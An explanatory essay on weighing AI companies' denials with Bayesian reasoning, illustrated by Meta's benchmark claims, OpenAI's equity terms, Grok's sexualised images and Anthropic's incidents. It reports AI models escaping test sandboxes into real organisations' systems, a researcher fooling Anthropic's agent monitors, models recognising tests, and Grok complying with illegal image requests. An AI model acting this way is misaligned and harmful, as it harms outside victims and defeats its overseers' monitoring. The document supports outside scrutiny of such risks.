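# How outsiders should update on organisations' denials and negative disclosures about AI risk

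## What a denial is and how to weigh it

AI companies often say publicly that some danger from their own systems is absent or small. A company may reject an accusation, report that a search turned up nothing, or rate a risk as low. Outsiders such as regulators, journalists, customers and forecasters usually cannot see the test results, logs and internal messages behind these statements. They have to judge them from the wording, what they know about the company, and what they already believed.

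A denial is a statement that a specific allegation or concern is false. A negative disclosure is a statement, often volunteered, that something bad is absent, was not found in a search, or falls below some threshold. An outsider is anyone who must judge such a statement without access to the organisation's internal evidence.

A denial responds to an accusation, but an organisation can make a negative disclosure without being accused of anything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in October 2026 that it would disclose more incidents of its models acting without permission, but none as severe as those already public. The second part of that statement is a negative disclosure because it sets an upper limit on the severity of the incidents still to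 be disclosed. The arithmetic for weighing denials and negative disclosures is the same, so "denial" refers to both wherever the difference does not matter.

### Four common forms

In late November 2026 some users accused Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of deliberately spoiling their machine-learning projects. Edwin Wee Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied on X that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026). He added that Claude makes mistakes, which other AI agents may catch, and that mistakes are not sabotage. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Claude als Saboteur?* that Anthropic had issued no formal statement by then, though Arbus wrote as "we". Arbus also conceded a mistake in June, when Anthropic applied certain safeguards to some language-model research in the first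 two days after it launched its model Fable 5.

Companies often imply "we found no evidence" rather than state it outright. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, each a single attempt by a model at a task, and reported three incidents, implying that it found no others. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

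In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a developer's own assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models. One of the risks was automated research and development, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI researchers. The company said its models did not meet its threshold for extra safeguards, according to a wire story on the investor site Webull. It also said it was less confident of this than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests had stopped registering gains in capability.

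**"The risk is low."** In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", from "very low" in the previous report (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Misalignment risk here means roughly the risk that a model does serious harm by acting in ways its developers would reject.

To weigh any of these, an outsider first has to write down the concern, which is the specific claim the speaker wants to rule out, worded so that it is either true or false. "Claude sabotages research" is too vague, because it could mean that Anthropic trained the model to do so, or that the model does poor work on certain projects for reasons nobody intended. Arbus's sentence bears directly on the first claim and much less on the second. An outsider who doesn't separate them will either give the denial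 too much credit or dismiss it for failing to settle a question it wasn't about.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is the standard rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If a concern has a 20% probability of being true, the odds are 1 to 4, meaning one chance that it is true for every four that it is false. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two turns odds back into a probability, so 1 to 4 becomes 1/5, or 20%.

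The prior odds are the odds that a concern is true before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the concern is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the concern is false.

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. For every sick patient, four are healthy. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds that a patient is sick from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The likelihood ratio is also commonly called the Bayes factor (University of Dundee, *Bayes' rule*).

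A denial's likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the denial if the concern is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the concern is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the concern is true, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them. The ratio can be above 1 if organisations with something to hide are more likely to issue denials than those without.

The weight of a denial depends on how often guilty companies deny compared with innocent ones. People often dismiss a denial because a guilty company would say the same, which may well be true but leaves out how often innocent companies deny. If guilty companies deny 55% of the time and innocent ones 80% of the time, a denial is still some evidence of innocence. It carries no information only when the two rates are equal, for instance when a company routinely denies every allegation.

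The prior should already include the allegation. If a stranger's post moved an outsider from 5% to 20%, the outsider should start from 20% when weighing the denial and not count the post again. People will have different priors, and the odds form separates that disagreement from any disagreement about the denial. Two people can agree that the denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.69, yet the one who starts at 50% ends at about 41% and the one who starts at 2% ends at about 1.4%.

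### Mistaken denials and lies

An organisation may issue a false denial sincerely, because it doesn't know about the problem, or it may know and deny the problem anyway. The numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a denial if the problem exists, has to include both cases.

The chance of knowing, *k*, is the probability that the organisation is aware of the problem, given that the problem exists. The chance of a false denial, *f*, is the probability that it denies the problem, given that it knows. Let *s* be the probability that an organisation denies when it believes it has nothing to hide. Then:

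chance of a denial if the concern is true = (1 − *k*) × *s* + *k* × *f*

chance of a denial if the concern is false = *s*

The formula uses the same *s* for an organisation with no problem and for one that does not know it has a problem. Both should answer alike, because their situations look the same from the inside. This is a simplification, since an organisation with an undiscovered problem may have had hints of it, and those hints may make its lawyers cautious.

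Suppose the prior probability that an organisation has a problem is 20%. An organisation without the problem denies having it 80% of the time. An organisation with the problem knows about it half the time, and it denies the problem 80% of the time if unaware and 30% of the time if aware. The chance of a denial if the concern is true is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. After a denial, the odds fall from 0.25 to about 0.17, and the probability that the concern is true falls from 20% to about 15%.

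The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 hypothetical organisations that each face an allegation of this kind, 20 of which have the problem.

| | Deny | Do not deny |
|---|---|---|
| No problem (80) | 64 | 16 |
| Problem, organisation unaware (10) | 8 | 2 |
| Problem, organisation aware (10) | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |
| Share with the problem | 11 of 75, about 15% | 9 of 25, 36% |

So 75 organisations issue denials, and 11 of those denials are false. Eight of the 11 come from organisations that believe what they are saying. On these numbers, an outsider who still worries after hearing a denial should worry mostly about the organisation's ignorance, which a reputation for honesty does little to rule out.

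If the chance of knowing rises to 90% and the chance of a false denial falls to 5%, the chance of a denial if the concern is true becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is 0.16, and the probability that the concern is true falls from 20% to about 4%. The denial could be worded identically in both cases, because the difference comes from how likely the organisation is to know about the problem and to deny it falsely.

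Neither change does the job alone. If the organisation becomes more honest but no better informed (*k* at 50%, *f* at 5%), the denial brings the concern down to about 12%. If it becomes better informed but no more honest (*k* at 90%, *f* at 30%), the concern falls to about 10%. Dividing the formula through by *s* shows why:

likelihood ratio = (1 − *k*) + *k* × (*f* / *s*)

The first term comes from the organisation's possible ignorance of the problem, which honesty cannot remove. If an organisation never lies but would know of the problem only half the time, the ratio cannot fall below 0.5, so its denial can lower a 20% concern only to 11%. The second term depends on *f* relative to *s*. A 30% chance of a false denial weakens the evidence more if innocent organisations deny 40% of the time than if they nearly always do.

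Which term matters more depends on the concern. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who said it had fired them for warning about the dangers of AI. OpenAI denied this (CNA, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*, 2026) and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). A company almost certainly knows why it dismissed someone, at least if the people who made the decision also drafted the statement. The ignorance term is then close to zero, so the weight of the denial depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI would misstate its reasons.

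The 141,006 runs are a different case, because Anthropic might fully intend to report a fourth incident and simply not have found it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this doubt about *k* in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in response to the company's argument that its monitoring would catch badly behaved models. He asked whether Anthropic could be sure it would notice, given that it had missed the three incidents until events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

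His verdict on the risk report as a whole depended on the other term. He called the report a moderately positive update, presuming that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Much of what it disclosed was alarming, but he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected the company to reveal them all. So an admission of faults can lower an outsider's concern if the outsider had already assumed the faults and learns from the admission that the speaker is candid.

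Repeating a denial adds little evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two denials, which in the first example would take the concern from 15% to about 11%, is legitimate only if the second denial could have come out differently from the first. If a spokesperson repeats on Tuesday what a colleague said on Monday, relying on the same internal briefing, outsiders learn almost nothing new.

The percentages in these examples are invented. A real estimate of the chance that an organisation would know about a problem depends on how it tests and monitors its systems, and an estimate of the chance that it would issue a false denial depends on what it stands to gain and what legal penalties it could face.

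### If a denial reassures, its absence must worry

In the first example 25 of the 100 organisations do not deny, and nine of those have the problem. An outsider who lets a denial move the concern from 20% to 15% is therefore committed to letting the lack of one move it from 20% to 36%. The two results, weighted by how often each occurs, have to average out to the starting point:

0.75 × 14.7% + 0.25 × 36% = 11% + 9% = 20%

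Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), gave this rule its name. The proof takes two lines. Either the evidence *E* turns up or it does not, so the probability of a hypothesis *H* is the probability of *H* with *E* plus the probability of *H* without *E*. Rewriting each part as a conditional probability gives:

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

The prior equals the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that probability theorists call this result the law of total expectation or the law of iterated expectations.

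The rule governs the size of the changes as well as their direction. In the first example, a denial is three times as likely as no denial, so a denial lowers the concern by about 5 points and its absence raises it by 16. The more reassuring an organisation's denial would be, the more worrying its absence should be. In the second example, where the organisation is better informed and more honest, a denial lowers the concern to 4% and its absence raises it to 52%.

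The 36% is an average over everything that could happen instead of a denial, including an admission, which would settle the matter, and a "no comment", which might mean very little. An outsider who knows which one happened can therefore make a better estimate than the average.

Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of the rule with an account by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, since they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. Both fear and calm in prison counted against her. Critics of AI companies can make the same mistake by reading a denial as the lie one would expect and silence as a sign of something to hide, when at most one of the two can raise the probability of the concern. A company's defenders make the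 opposite error when they take a denial as reassurance but treat a missing denial as an ordinary matter of communications policy. If a missing denial doesn't raise the probability of the concern, a denial can't lower it.

To estimate the likelihood ratio in a real case, an outsider has to answer four questions. The first is what the denial rules out, which determines the concern the ratio is about. A denial can be strong evidence against one claim and worthless against a closely related one. The second is what the speaker could know, which determines the chance of knowing. The third is what the speaker would lose by making a false statement, which largely determines the chance of a false denial. The fourth is who has checked. A reviewer with access to internal evidence may find a problem that the organisation missed, or make a lie harder to sustain, so the answer can change both the chance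 of knowing and the chance of a false denial.

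## What the words of a denial rule out

Company statements often rule out less than a quick reading suggests. A speaker may choose narrow words to mislead, or a lawyer may trim a sentence to what the company can prove. The accusation may also be narrow, and the reply may simply match it.

### Six parts of a statement

The literal content of a statement is what must be the case for it to be true. An outsider can find it by examining six parts of the sentence.

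| Part | What to ask | Wording that narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is this about? | "Grok", "this model", "our employees" |
| Verb | Which act or event? | "trained to", "designed to", "clawed back" |
| Time | Which period? | "currently", "is", "since launch" |
| Scope | Which cases? | "naked", "in the runs we reviewed" |
| Threshold | How bad must it be to count, and who decides? | "material", "severe", "low" |
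| Source of knowledge | What does the speaker base this on? | "not aware", "no evidence", "to our knowledge" |

Arbus's reply to the sabotage accusations has no time limit, no threshold and no hedge about what Anthropic knows. Its main limit is the verb "trained to", which describes an aim and so does not rule out unintended faults. It also does not rule out safeguards that Anthropic adds after training and that make Claude less useful for certain research. "Designed to" and "programmed to" narrow a denial in the same way.

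Some denials depend on a threshold, which the speaker usually sets. When Altman said that the incidents OpenAI had yet to disclose were no more severe than the public ones, he was relying on his own ranking of severity. Someone who ranks incidents by how long the model's behaviour went unnoticed could disagree with him without either of them being wrong about the facts. "Material" has a definition in securities law, but in a blog post, "not material" may mean only that the speaker thinks the matter is unimportant.

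"We are not aware of any such incidents" describes only what the speaker knows, so it can be true because nobody looked. "We found no evidence" can mean either that a search found nothing or that nobody searched. A careful company that has not looked will say "not aware" rather than "there have been no such incidents", so the flat denial from a careful company suggests that somebody checked. From a careless company, the two wordings carry about the same information.

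Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs was more informative than a bare "no evidence" because it gave the size of the search. Rep. Casar's office later asked questions about time, subject and scope, and without the answers nobody can say exactly what the review ruled out.

Once the parts of the statement are clear, an outsider can test how much it rules out by trying to describe a realistic situation in which the concern and every word of the statement are both true. If one comes to mind easily, the statement is weak evidence against that concern. The situation has to be realistic because every sentence has loopholes for someone determined to find them, and a reader who treats far-fetched loopholes as likely can't learn anything from any denial.

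### What listeners infer

People rarely hear only the literal content of a statement. Because they assume that the speaker is trying to be relevant and informative, a speaker can convey something without stating it, and this unstated content is called an implicature. If a journalist asks whether a model has ever left its test environment and a company replies that no customer data was ever at risk, many readers will hear "no", although the company has not said so.

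President Bill Clinton gave the best-known example in January 1998, when the journalist Jim Lehrer asked him about Monica Lewinsky and he replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". Investigators later found that there had been one, but that it had ended months earlier. The sentence was true because it was in the present tense, but many viewers took it to cover the past as well.

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses this exchange to introduce paltering, which it defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It contrasts paltering with lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which leaves a listener's mistaken belief uncorrected. A seller who knows his car has failed to start twice this year lies by commission if he tells a buyer it has never had problems. He palters if he says it drives smoothly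 and started last week in the freezing cold.

Their experiments tested how willing people are to palter and how well it works. In one, 550 online participants imagined selling that car to a buyer who had asked about past problems. One group chose between the truth and the flat lie, and the other chose between the truth and the palter. A sale brought a $1 bonus, and the researchers set the chance of a sale at 30% for the truth, 80% for the lie and 60% for the palter. Although paltering paid less on average than lying, 71% of the participants who could palter did so, against 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated the palter as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for the lie.

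A second experiment measured the effect on listeners. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was in fact a member of the research team. The land was worth far more for commercial building than for housing, and the students asked how the buyer planned to use it. Every buyer planned commercial building. Some admitted it, some claimed to plan housing, and some paltered by saying that they had only ever developed residential property before.

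| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Lowest price sellers would accept | Honesty rating after the truth came out (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

The true statement (the palter) deceived almost as many students as the lie, even though they had asked a direct question and had money at stake. The differences were not statistically significant. An earlier pilot study had found that ordinary people can tell paltering from lying when a researcher gives them definitions and the true facts, but someone reading a company's denial does not have the true facts.

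Speakers judge their own paltering leniently. In an online version of the land negotiation, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they learned the truth, rated it at 2.8. Even among buyers told to answer accurately and directly, 20% paltered. An executive can therefore think of herself as truthful and never state a falsehood, yet regularly leave people with false impressions. Her record is good evidence about her literal claims but much weaker evidence about what she implies.

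A direct question seems to make paltering harder to excuse. In the last experiment, 255 participants imagined that they had paltered about the car's engine, either after the buyer asked about it or after the buyer only assumed that it had problems. Those who had been asked rated themselves as less ethical (2.74 against 3.41). This gives journalists and officials a modest reason to put their exact concern to a company as a yes-or-no question.

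These were small-stakes experiments with students and online workers, whereas a corporate spokesperson has lawyers, colleagues and a reputation to consider. The finding that people will give up money to avoid a flat lie probably carries over to companies, since a flat lie is also easier to prove in court, but the percentages should not be applied to them.

Harvard later concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about who handled this paper's data, three of her four co-authors answered that Gino had helped to collect data only for a survey of 184 executives, and the fourth did not know. The survey's figures therefore deserve less trust than the experiments. In it, 52% of the executives admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations and 21% admitted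 to lying outright.

*When intents to educate can misinform* describes inadvertent paltering, in which a speaker misleads with true statements without wanting to deceive or realising that the words mislead. An outsider usually cannot tell whether paltering is deliberate, and does not need to when updating on a denial, because the listener ends up with the same unsupported belief either way.

### One sentence and two concerns

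An example with invented numbers shows how much the preference for paltering over lying matters when an outsider updates on a denial. Suppose that 100 companies are accused of inflating a model's scores on a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Of these, 20 trained the model on the test questions, 20 inflated the scores another way, and 60 did neither. Every company knows what it did.

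Of the 60 innocent companies, 80% reply "we did not train on the test questions". 70% of the companies that used a different route say the same, because it is true of them too. Only 10% of the companies that did train on the questions say it, because for them it would be an outright lie.

| | Companies | Issue the denial | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test questions | 20 | 2 | 3% |
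| Inflated the scores another way | 20 | 14 | 22% |
| Did neither | 60 | 48 | 75% |

The denial cuts the probability that the company trained on the test questions from 20% to 3%. The probability that it inflated its scores another way rises from 20% to 22%, because the denial is strong evidence against the first explanation but hardly any against the second.

A narrow denial can be worse news than that. Suppose innocent companies usually say more when they can, for instance that the published scores come from the same model customers can download, and only 20% of them stop at the narrow denial. Then the companies making the narrow denial are 12 innocent ones, 14 that inflated their scores another way and 2 liars, so the probability of inflation another way is now 50%.

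When a company issues a narrow denial, an outsider should ask whether it could easily have made a broader one and would have wanted to. A narrow denial means little if the accusation was about one specific act, or if the company's lawyers narrow all its statements, whether or not the company is guilty. It is suspicious when the public accusation was broad and an innocent company would have had good reason to answer it in full.

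Later evidence bears on statements by Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Journalists kept following up all three because they were already controversial, so we can't estimate from them how often such statements prove unreliable. Musk's statement, about images of children made by his company's chatbot, directly concerns harm from an AI system. Meta's is about how a company reports its model's abilities, which bears on risk only indirectly, though developers rely on similar tests of ability to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's statements were about employment terms, and they mainly show what the company's denials are like.

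### Meta and the Llama 4 test sets

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. An online post attributed to a Meta employee who had resigned in protest alleged that the company had trained them on test sets, the questions developers use to evaluate a model after training. Training on those questions inflates a model's score. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, replied on X that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that" (Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reproduces his reply).

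Al-Dahle's denial was strongly worded. He named a specific act, training on test sets, put no limit on time or scope, and did not hedge about what he knew. "We would never do that" adds little, because nobody can check a claim about character. He hedged only in the next sentence, where he said Meta's "best understanding" was that users were seeing uneven quality because the software running the model was not yet stable. The denial ruled out only training on test sets, so it left open whether the model that earned the scores was the one Meta had released.

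Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by having people vote between pairs of answers. In a statement that the developer Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, the site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had correctly called the entry experimental but had not mentioned that the results did not apply to the version anyone could download. This is close to a textbook case of paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, although Meta may have sincerely misread the site's policy.

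Nine months later Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. The Decoder reported that LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta's management, so he had some motive to make the story sound bad. But the LMArena episode had already confirmed one instance of what he described.

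LeCun's account does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, because using different models for different benchmarks is not the same as training on test sets. The denial remains unconfirmed, since outsiders cannot inspect what Meta trained the models on, and they should put a low but not negligible probability on the original allegation. Anyone who took the denial to mean that Llama 4's published scores were a fair guide to the released model was wrong. Al-Dahle's narrow answer was not suspicious at the time, because the allegation was about test sets.

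### OpenAI and departing employees' equity

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told the reporter that this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality", according to Vox (2024). About a day after the article, Altman posted his own account, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He repeated that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity", but conceded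 that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said that it should never have been there. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

These statements contain several claims, and the evidence treats them differently.

The documents that former employees then leaked to Vox did not contradict OpenAI's claim that it had never clawed back equity, but they showed that it had threatened to. In one letter, OpenAI told a departing employee that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The claim therefore did not address the worry that employees were being silenced. If people believe they will lose millions of dollars by refusing to sign, they sign, and the company never needs to take anything away. Some readers also wondered whether "vested equity" covered the profit-sharing units that OpenAI's staff held instead of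 ordinary shares.

The reply "This statement reflects reality" was an evasion. The question was whether something had changed, and the reply, much like Clinton's, was about the present. A listener would reasonably infer that OpenAI's terms had never threatened anyone's equity, but Altman's concession the next day showed that this was false. Taken literally, the reply is so vague that it is hard to say what could have refuted it.

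Altman's claim not to have known is the most damaged of the three. The leaked documents showed that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at stake, and Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that he did know. His signature proves that he approved the papers and could have read them, but not that he did read them. The "this" in his sentence might also refer either to the provision itself or to the way staff were using it on people who left. Most people would have understood him to mean that he was unaware of any such power, and on that reading the statement is probably false or at least careless.

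This bears on how outsiders learn about the dangers of AI models, though none of it was about those dangers. A company whose former staff cannot criticise it, or even say why they cannot, will face fewer contradictions when it makes reassuring statements about safety.

### Musk and the Grok images

From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, to undress or sexualise people in ordinary photographs, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 14 January 2026 Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." He added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses illegal requests, as NDTV's *"Literally Zero": Musk Says Unaware Of Grok Creating Minors' Explicit Images* reports.

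Almost every word of Musk's denial narrows the claim. "Not aware" limits it to what Musk knew. "Naked" leaves out bikinis, underwear and sexual poses, and "underage" leaves out the women who made up most of the victims. "Generated by Grok" may leave out other products that run on xAI's technology. "Literally zero" is the number of images Musk knew about, though it can be read as the total. *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images* noted at the time that he had not denied the existence of bikini pictures or sexualised edits.

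Two outside estimates were published eight days later. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were probably sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023, classed 101 images in a random sample of 20,000 from an 11-day period as sexualised images of children. That rate implies about 23,000 such images among the 4.6 million from that period, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

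Those figures do not contradict Musk, because the group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as "sexualised", as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains. The broad accusation was that Grok was sexualising women and children on a huge scale, and the figures show that he answered only a small part of it. By the reasoning about narrow denials, such a narrow answer should have worried an outsider, though in this case the images were already public.

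Better evidence against the literal claim came from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child abuse images. A week before Musk's post, it announced that users of a dark-web forum were sharing topless images of girls aged 11 to 13 and crediting Grok. The head of its hotline said the material "appears to have been created using the tool", according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). The charity considered these images clearly illegal, unlike anything it had found from Grok on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). The attribution relied on criminals' boasts and analysts' judgement, which are good evidence but not proof. Musk could have heard of the report and disbelieved it, so "not aware" might have been sincere. It is harder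 to believe that he had not heard of it, since it was in the international news while governments were opening investigations into his company.

In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that a man had used its technology to make nude images and videos of them as minors. They say he used a third-party app that sent its requests through xAI's servers, and that police arrested him in late December 2025, before Musk's post (Quartz). If their account is right, xAI's systems had already produced nude images of minors when Musk posted. His statement could still be true, because he may not have known and because, as WPLN noted, the man had not used Grok itself. The statement was therefore not strong evidence that no such images existed.

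The claim that Grok refuses illegal requests is easier to disprove, because it is about what the system does and not about what Musk knew. If the charity's attribution is right, Grok complied with at least some requests that British law treats as criminal. Musk's defenders can still interpret the claim as meaning that xAI programmed Grok to refuse, which, like "trained to", describes an intention. Regulators may settle some of this. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, published an update on its Grok investigation in October, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in December.

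Accusations should be read as carefully as denials. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That number was an estimate of sexualised images of children, a category that includes images of children in swimwear. It was extrapolated from 101 examples, with no claim about how many were illegal. Anyone who reads it as a count of illegal nude images will wrongly conclude that it disproves Musk's statement.

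## What the organisation could have known

A broad, unhedged and sincere denial tells an outsider almost nothing if the people who issued it had little chance of finding the problem. After working out what a statement rules out, an outsider therefore has to estimate *k*, the chance that those people would have known about the problem if it existed.

### What a clean search is worth

When a company searches its records and finds nothing, two numbers determine how much that is worth. Coverage, *c*, is the share of the relevant records that the search examined. Detection, *d*, is the share of the problems in those records that the search would notice. To find a problem, the search has to reach the right record and also recognise what is in it, so:

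chance of finding an existing problem = *c* × *d*

chance of missing it = 1 − *c* × *d*

An organisation that searches 70% of its records and notices 80% of the problems in them will find an existing problem 56% of the time. Although both rates are fairly high, it will miss the problem the other 44% of the time.

If the organisation has no other way of learning about the problem, its chance of knowing is *c* × *d*. For an organisation that always reports honestly, the likelihood ratio of "we found nothing" is then the chance that it missed the problem, 1 − *c* × *d*. The table applies this to a concern that starts at 20%.

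| Coverage | Detection | Chance of a miss | Concern after "we found nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 92% | 19% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | 15% |
| 70% | 80% | 44% | 10% |
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 2% |

In the first row, an honest company's true statement moves the concern by one percentage point. Outsiders are more likely to misjudge the second row, because a company that has searched every record sounds thorough.

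A company can easily publish the size of a search, but it may not know the detection rate, since nobody has a list of the problems that the search missed. It could measure the rate by planting problems and counting how many the search catches. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test on the software that Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so a real model that has to plan in writing would find this much harder.

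A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against many incidents than against one. If there are five incidents and the search has an independent 56% chance of catching each, it misses all five less than 2% of the time. But incidents with a common cause tend to be in the same overlooked place, so a search that misses one may miss them all.

### The rule of three

Testers often have a different kind of clean result, in which they ran a model *n* times and never saw some behaviour. If the runs are independent, then by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

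The bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a 1-in-20 chance. If the behaviour has probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With few runs, this approximation overestimates the bound, giving 30% for ten runs when the exact answer is 26%.

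The rule fails when the trials are not independent. If a tester runs the same ten tasks a hundred times each, and the behaviour depends mostly on the task, the thousand runs provide little more evidence than ten would. The bound is then nearer 26% than 0.3%. The rule also requires the tester to notice every case. If the tester notices only 80% of cases, a thousand runs count as about 800, and the bound rises to 3/800, or nearly 0.4%.

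The hardest assumption to check is that the trials resemble the conditions that matter. In late July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, about one run in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5, through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. The two counts use different definitions, and Anthropic's mixes several models and many kinds of test. Still, if Anthropic's review had found nothing, the rule of three would have put the rate below one in 47,000, and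 applying that limit to the institute's exercise would have underestimated the rate there by a factor of thousands.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Even a sound upper bound on the rate of incidents can allow many of them. If customers run a model ten million times, a bound of 0.3% allows up to 30,000 incidents.

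### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic published its account of the break-ins in July 2026 and revised it in September, and outsiders can trace how much the company could have known at each stage.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests two days later and had identified three incidents by the following day. In each, Anthropic had given Claude a simulated network to break into and told it that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and Claude entered the systems of real organisations.

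The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. If a journalist had asked in early July whether Claude had ever hacked a real company, a spokesperson could have said no in good faith, and the answer would have been very weak evidence. The lack of complaints would not have helped, because the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

The 30 July report's figure of 141,006 runs counted only the runs that the search had covered. The report described them as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, so a reader could reasonably think the figure included all such runs. Anthropic had been in a hurry to disclose and had relied on an AI agent to find transcripts of the relevant runs, and the agent missed a set of them. On 9 September, Anthropic reported that staff had found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts to share with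 METR, and that it contained a fourth incident.

The fourth incident, older than the others, happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic was less concerned about it than about the rest, largely because the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task. The first search had found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and the true share is lower if more incidents remain undiscovered.

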